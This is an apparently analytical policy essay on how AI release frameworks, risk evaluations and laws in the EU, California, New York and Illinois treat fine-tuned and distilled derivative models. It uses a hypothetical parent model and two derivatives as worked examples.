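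OpenAI's approach suits derivatives because it tests the file itself. Heron-Legal would score 75 in chemistry after training, and the developer would not need to know how much of that came from Heron. But the two questions concern only dangerous abilities. A developer could answer no to both and still give rivals much of its model's programming skill or, as outsiders found with gpt-oss, reveal facts about its training data.

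### Meta's comparison with the parent

Meta did not count Muse Glimmer as "Frontier AI" because it is "generally less capable than Muse Spark", according to the model card on Hugging Face. But general ability is not the test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026. There, a model is Frontier if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models, in any one of the three risk areas (chemical and biological, cyber, and loss of control).
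- It is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.

A small student model will rarely meet the last condition. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 30 billion weights would need about 556 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Meta counts the computation used to train and later modify the model, and does not mention the computation that went into the model's teacher.

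The label matters because Meta wrote the framework's requirements for Frontier models. Meta rated Glimmer anyway, but inferred two of the three ratings from Spark 1.0's.

Such an inference is sound under certain conditions. In a risk area d, let s_d be the most that outsiders could get from the student, t_d the most they could get from the parent if they had its weights, and τ_d the level that counts as dangerous. The student is safe in that area if

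s_d ≤ t_d < τ_d.

This has to hold in every relevant area, and t_d must not depend on refusals, monitoring or anything else that protects only a hosted model. For example, suppose a score of 60 on a hacking test is dangerous. Heron scores 50 as hosted but would reach 70 after fine-tuning. Wren scores 45 as released and 62 after fine-tuning. Publishing Wren would let others fine-tune it past the dangerous level, even though it is weaker than Heron both before and after fine-tuning and Heron's hosted score is below 60.

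Meta's framework accounts for this difference. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can only send prompts. For an open-weight release, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it commits to training the model in each relevant area to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Spark 1.0 was a hosted model, so its "moderate or lower" cyber rating may not reflect that kind of training. The model card mentions no such training for Glimmer either. The inference may still be right, but the card lacks the evidence the framework would require for an open-weight Frontier model.

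To show that a student is weaker than its parent in every area, a developer also has to test it in every area. If those tests include enough fine-tuning, the developer can compare the student's scores directly with the dangerous level and no longer needs the comparison with the parent.

Fine-tuned copies need a different rule. When a minor modification increases a Frontier model's abilities in a risk area, Meta presumes that the model's risk rating stays the same and requires at least equivalent safeguards. Heron-Legal's training did the opposite by teaching the model to decline chemistry questions, so the wording doesn't quite cover it. Extending the presumption to such copies would be sensible because people can easily reverse that training.

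The framework also allows Meta to deploy a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its example for biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous requests and 40% under typical attacks. Those figures would mean little for an open-weight model unless its refusals also survived further training.

### Thinking Machines' staged access

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A release might start with hosted access for a few organisations, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build protective tools, while vetted researchers examined its internal workings. The public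 would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

The company does not assume that every model will eventually be released with open weights. It might keep a model hosted indefinitely, or publish the weights later if improved defences have made that safe enough.

Hosted fine-tuning would provide some of the information that made waiting worthwhile in the calculation above. The developer could see what people manage to train Wren to do while it can still cut off their access. But people planning serious misuse have good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, so a year of hosting without incident would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

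Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those answers, a developer could go through every stage and learn too little to change its decision.

For its Inkling models, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. It relied on the fine-tuned variants, its own safety tests and four outside organisations, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add such risk. It said that finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

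That broader question matters especially for distilled students. Wren might score no higher than a large open model but run on a home computer, so people who could not afford the larger model's hardware would gain the ability. Comparing only the models' best scores would miss this.

None of these three approaches is designed to detect whether outsiders could recover the parent's weights. If Heron's developer published several low-rank copies and tested each one separately, every copy might pass even though outsiders could combine them to reconstruct Heron. If the tests included thorough fine-tuning, they should already have revealed most of Heron's dangerous abilities, but outsiders would still obtain the exact weights the developer meant to keep private.

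### Marginal risk since 2024

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with what was already public, a practice that policymakers discussed in detail in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered a study of powerful AI models with widely available weights, and NTIA published its findings in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. It defined marginal risks and benefits by three conditions:

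1. They are greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
2. They are greater than those of smaller AI models and of other technologies, such as search engines.
3. They go beyond those of models whose weights people can already download.

NTIA considered the third condition most relevant when a government decides whether to restrict future releases. It used the concept partly to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

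The agency concluded that the evidence at the time was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and how long open models take to match the best closed ones. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after someone had released it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. In late 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what was already available. They also argue that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later. They propose "delta evaluation triggers", which seem to be agreed changes that would prompt a new evaluation.

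The result can depend on what the release is compared with. Tse and colleagues would compare an open release with proprietary models as well as public tools. If Heron is available through a paid service, the comparison should use what people can get from that service, not the score Heron reaches without safeguards. Heron's developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do neither for Wren. Using the score without safeguards would ignore this difference and make Wren look as though it adds nothing.

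### Small additions that accumulate

Even a careful comparison can fail when developers repeat it. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous chemistry, and developers agree that an increase of less than 5 points is too small to matter. If they compare each new release with the best open model at the time, five releases could raise the top score to almost 75 without any single increase reaching 5 points.

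| Release | Best open score before | Score of the new model | Increase over the best open model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 53 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 56 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 59 | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 62 | 65 | 3 | 15 |

Even when every developer is careful and honest, each can correctly report an immaterial increase while their releases together raise the best open score by 15 points. If the test has a margin of error of 4 points, each developer may even report no detectable difference from existing models.

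If developers set a fixed threshold and refused to publish any model that scored above 60, the fourth model in the series would stay private. OpenAI uses this kind of threshold when it asks whether a model reaches High. But once someone else publishes a model that scores 62, withholding another model with the same score prevents little harm and deprives people of its other uses.

A company can also change its own threshold. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed not to release a high-risk model. The April 2026 version allows deployment of such a model with sufficient safeguards. Meta also broadened its definition of high risk in that version to include models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, not just those that would "uniquely enable" one, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

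Developers could also measure every release from the same starting point. With a total allowance of 8 points above the original 50, the third model would fail because it brings the increase to 9. Meta uses a fixed baseline when it chooses which catastrophes to consider. It asks whether an outcome is already achievable with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so earlier AI releases don't change the baseline. But in Meta's studies of how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use existing AI models, so the baseline can shift as new models are released.

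A cumulative limit seems the most direct solution, but it is hard to apply fairly. The third developer in the example added no more than the first two, yet it alone would have to withhold its model. The limit would also require someone to track the total across companies and countries, which no single developer can do.

Others reply that a higher score does not always mean more harm, because defenders can use the same models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

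This is a real benefit, though giving vetted defenders better access to closed models might have provided it too. The balance also varies by subject. A software company can send out a fix quickly once a model has found a flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. If defenders had time to use the hacking skills first, the 15 points in the example would be more worrying in biology than on a hacking test.

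### The 2026 dispute over open weights

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American systems through distillation.

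On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

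The letter also defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and distinguishes it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which the signatories want to address through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The measures he supports include action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that open weights necessarily favour defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years.

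Neither side wants a general ban, and both want targeted action against unauthorised distillation. They differ mainly over how much evidence a developer should need before release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, while Amodei wants tests to settle the question beforehand. Because nobody can recall the weights, waiting for demonstrated harm means that the first harmful model will stay in circulation. But mandatory testing could delay useful models, and Amodei says that it would have to be global to be effective.

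Both sides also have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from many small developers needing chips, and that OpenAI signed a defence of distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models without permission. The editorial accepts that weights cannot be recalled but treats this as a problem to work on, not a reason to stop publishing them. These commercial interests justify examining each company's evidence closely, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

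AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed that in return they should have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, provided that each version passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers now choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

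The Manhattan Institute admits that suitable models would have to fall within a narrow range: strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. Distilled students would meet the last requirement better than fine-tuned copies. The effect of the safety requirement depends on how evaluators define passing. If they compared each release with the latest Chinese model, scheduled releases could add up like the five in the table. If they used a fixed threshold, a company might sometimes have nothing it could publish on time, and the institute's plan would have to allow for that.

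### What publishing a derivative achieves

Publishing a distilled student instead of its parent limits what the developer permanently loses control of. If Heron's developer is wrong about Wren, it can't withdraw Wren's abilities, but it can still monitor Heron, add safeguards to it or switch it off. The developer can also publish Heron later, as Meta did with a version of Spark.

However, a harmless release of Wren would not be good evidence that Heron is safe to publish, so the developer would still need to test Heron. People may have caused no harm with Wren only because it was too weak to help them.

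Heron-Legal still has most of Heron's abilities, so publishing it is nearly the same as irreversibly releasing Heron. The developer should apply the same standard to both.

Keeping a parent private also limits access to its abilities only temporarily. On cyber tasks, the best open Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to AISI figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. That may be long enough for companies to fix software vulnerabilities that a private model has found. The same delay would help much less in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years.

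## How laws count fine-tuned and distilled models

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines wrote their own release rules and can change them, but developers must also follow the law. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed the threshold take on extra duties.

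### Why compute fits derivatives poorly

Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, by counting about six operations per weight per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present.

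Training compute is an especially weak proxy for the capability of derivative models. A fine-tuned copy gets most of its ability from its parent's pretraining rather than from the compute spent on fine-tuning. A distilled student benefits from its teacher's training, so it can be more capable than its own compute would suggest.

Suppose Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Turning it into Heron-Legal took another 10²³ (0.05% as many), and training Wren took 3 × 10²⁴ (1.5% as many). The developer earns more than $500 million a year and offers all three models in Europe and in the three states.

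### Providers and modifiers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models and further ones for the most advanced models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market, has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

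The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk". Its provider also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

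The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

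When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model. Heron-Legal therefore counts as part of Heron in the EU, and the developer's duties for Heron extend to it.

An outsider who modifies Heron-Legal becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Heron. Outsiders who can neither learn nor estimate the original compute instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

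Even expensive fine-tuning would use far less than a third of Heron's compute. One of the Commission's worked examples implies that a data-centre chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $3 per chip-hour, $5 million, which is about the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss, would buy roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5% of Heron's compute. If Heron's compute were secret and hard to estimate, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ would apply. This is 20 times lower than the ordinary threshold, and the same spending would come close to it.

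The rule is less clear about changes that use little compute but have large effects. Removing a model's refusals, for example, might take a tiny amount of compute and still change its systemic risk significantly. Under the guidelines, whoever did this could still count as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that reading harder to support, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

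A new provider's documentation covers only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the risk-related duties.

### Teacher outputs and inherited weights

A provider compares a model with the 10²⁵ threshold by adding up the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic training data that is not public, even samples the provider later discarded. It does not include generating public data or training the parent model used in distillation. The 2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Heron therefore do not count towards Wren's total, but the operations Heron used to write Wren's training answers do.

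Those answers add very little. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight per token, so two million answers of 1,000 tokens each required

2 × 200 billion × 2 billion = 8 × 10²⁰ operations,

or less than 0.03% of Wren's own training.

The total could have been much higher if the developer had instead trained Wren on Heron's probabilities throughout. With 8 billion weights, Wren's 3 × 10²⁴ operations correspond to about 62.5 trillion training tokens. Running Heron on all of them would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to put Wren over the threshold. The guidelines do not directly cover this case. Calculating probabilities for existing text may not count as generating synthetic data, but it contributes to the student's capabilities, so it should probably be included under the general rule.

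If a provider initializes a model with existing weights, it has to count the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. A student that began as a pruned copy of Heron would therefore exceed 10²⁵ FLOP from the start, while a student with the same test scores that began from random weights might not.

It is also somewhat unclear whether Wren is a separate model. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. If Wren counted as further development of Heron, the developer's systemic-risk duties would cover it. But a lifecycle begins with a large pretraining run, and Wren had its own, so it is more natural to treat Wren as a new model.

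### Limits of the open-source exemption

Providers of some open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, they have to publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence would not qualify if it allowed only research or required companies with many users to get separate permission. It can include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

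The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so Heron-Legal could not qualify, but Wren could if it is a separate model below the threshold.

Even exempt providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content, because the Commission recognises that open weights do not necessarily reveal much about the training data. The summary could help an outsider learn about a parent model. If Heron-Legal counts as the same model as Heron, its summary would presumably have to cover Heron's pretraining data as well as the contracts used for fine-tuning.

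### Frontier models in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements include publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk and protecting whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heron-Legal's total is therefore 2.001 × 10²⁶ operations, which makes it a frontier model, but Wren is far below the threshold.

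New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally covered some distilled models too. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a clause that included models trained from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

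Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the clause and brought the definition of a frontier model into line with California's. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original clause would have been difficult to apply to Wren. At $3 an hour for each chip, Wren's whole training cost about $5.1 million, just above the limit, but most of that paid for pretraining on public text. Generating Heron's answers and training Wren on them took less than 10²¹ operations, or perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Wren might also have been too weak to count as having "similar or equivalent capabilities".

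Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised the original law's treatment of distillation and argued more generally that New York had no practical way to enforce the law against foreign developers with no US presence. The amendment dropped distilled models from the law, which removed one group of models affected by the enforcement problem but did not solve it.

Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, though many duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the California and New York definitions and adds mandatory independent audits. The Illinois law also counts later fine-tuning, but its definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause.

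The state definitions are less clear when someone other than the original developer does the fine-tuning. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before the governor signed it, counts the original run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If an outsider uses 10²³ operations on Heron-Legal, the result could be a frontier model because Heron's training counts towards the total. The outsider might then become a "frontier developer" after a modest amount of work.

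But the bill also defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording supports counting only the outsider's own compute, which was a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. That reading seems more sensible, though the text does not settle the question. The question matters less in practice for small companies. Many of the heavier requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

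### The three models under each law

This table applies the most natural reading of each law to the example. The New York and Illinois entries assume that those states' laws have taken effect.

| Model | Duties in the EU | Duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Heron (2 × 10²⁶) | Its developer has systemic-risk duties | Its developer has the duties of a large frontier developer |
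| Heron-Legal (10²³ more) | The developer's duties for Heron also cover this copy | The developer's frontier-model duties also cover this copy |
| An outsider's version of Heron-Legal (another 10²³) | The outsider probably has none | Uncertain whether Heron's compute counts against the outsider |
| Wren (3 × 10²⁴) | Its developer has ordinary general-purpose duties, reduced if the open-source exemption applies | None based on Wren itself |

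Wren's entry for Europe is the least certain. It would change if Heron's probability calculations put Wren over 10²⁵ operations, if the Commission treated Wren and Heron as one model, or if it designated Wren because of its abilities. If another company had trained Wren on Heron answers it had bought, that company would be the provider, and Heron's developer would have no provider duties for Wren.

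### Bills against unauthorized distillation

In late 2026, Congress was considering several bills on unauthorized distillation but does not appear to have passed any. These bills would penalize foreign organizations for taking capabilities from American models without permission, whereas the laws above regulate models according to their risks.

The bill that has advanced furthest is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly query and copy American models, then consider trade restrictions or sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April 2026. It had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation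 Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

A bipartisan Senate counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a third bill, from October, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on countering such attacks.

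The executive branch has also promised action. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had neither put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. On 20 November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

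The Center for Data Innovation doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can stop industrial-scale extraction. It supports the House bill as a starting point but considers its definition of extraction too broad because it relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. Under that definition, the same two million answers could be lawful or unlawful training data depending on the terms Heron's developer had set.

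The full titles of the House and Senate bills refer to extracting features of "closed-source" models. An organisation that distilled Heron through a paid service might therefore face sanctions, while one that downloaded and distilled Wren would probably fall outside both bills. If so, publishing a derivative would give outsiders a lawful source for whatever part of Heron's ability the derivative has.

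### What compute, ancestry and ability each miss

All four laws use compute as their main threshold. This threshold misses student models like Wren, whose abilities come partly from compute that the laws do not count. The California Legislature acknowledged a related limit in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

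Fixed thresholds also cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the EU's lower threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A higher threshold would cover fewer weaker models, but capable distilled models could stay below it more easily.

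The four laws consider a model's origin mainly when it inherits another model's weights. If a developer fine-tunes its own model, the parent model's compute counts towards the fine-tuned copy. The EU also counts the parent's compute towards students initialized with its weights. None of the laws now regulates a student simply because it was distilled from a frontier model. New York's original clause would have done so for some students, but a rule based only on origin would also cover students too weak to add any danger. It would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders often cannot prove which model a student was distilled from.

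The EU comes closest to judging ability directly, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from that category, so teaching Heron-Legal to refuse chemistry questions would not exempt it. But the standard is relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, so a student model could become able to help with a dangerous task and still be too far behind them to qualify. Designation might also come only after release, when the Commission could impose duties on the provider but nobody could recall the downloaded weights.
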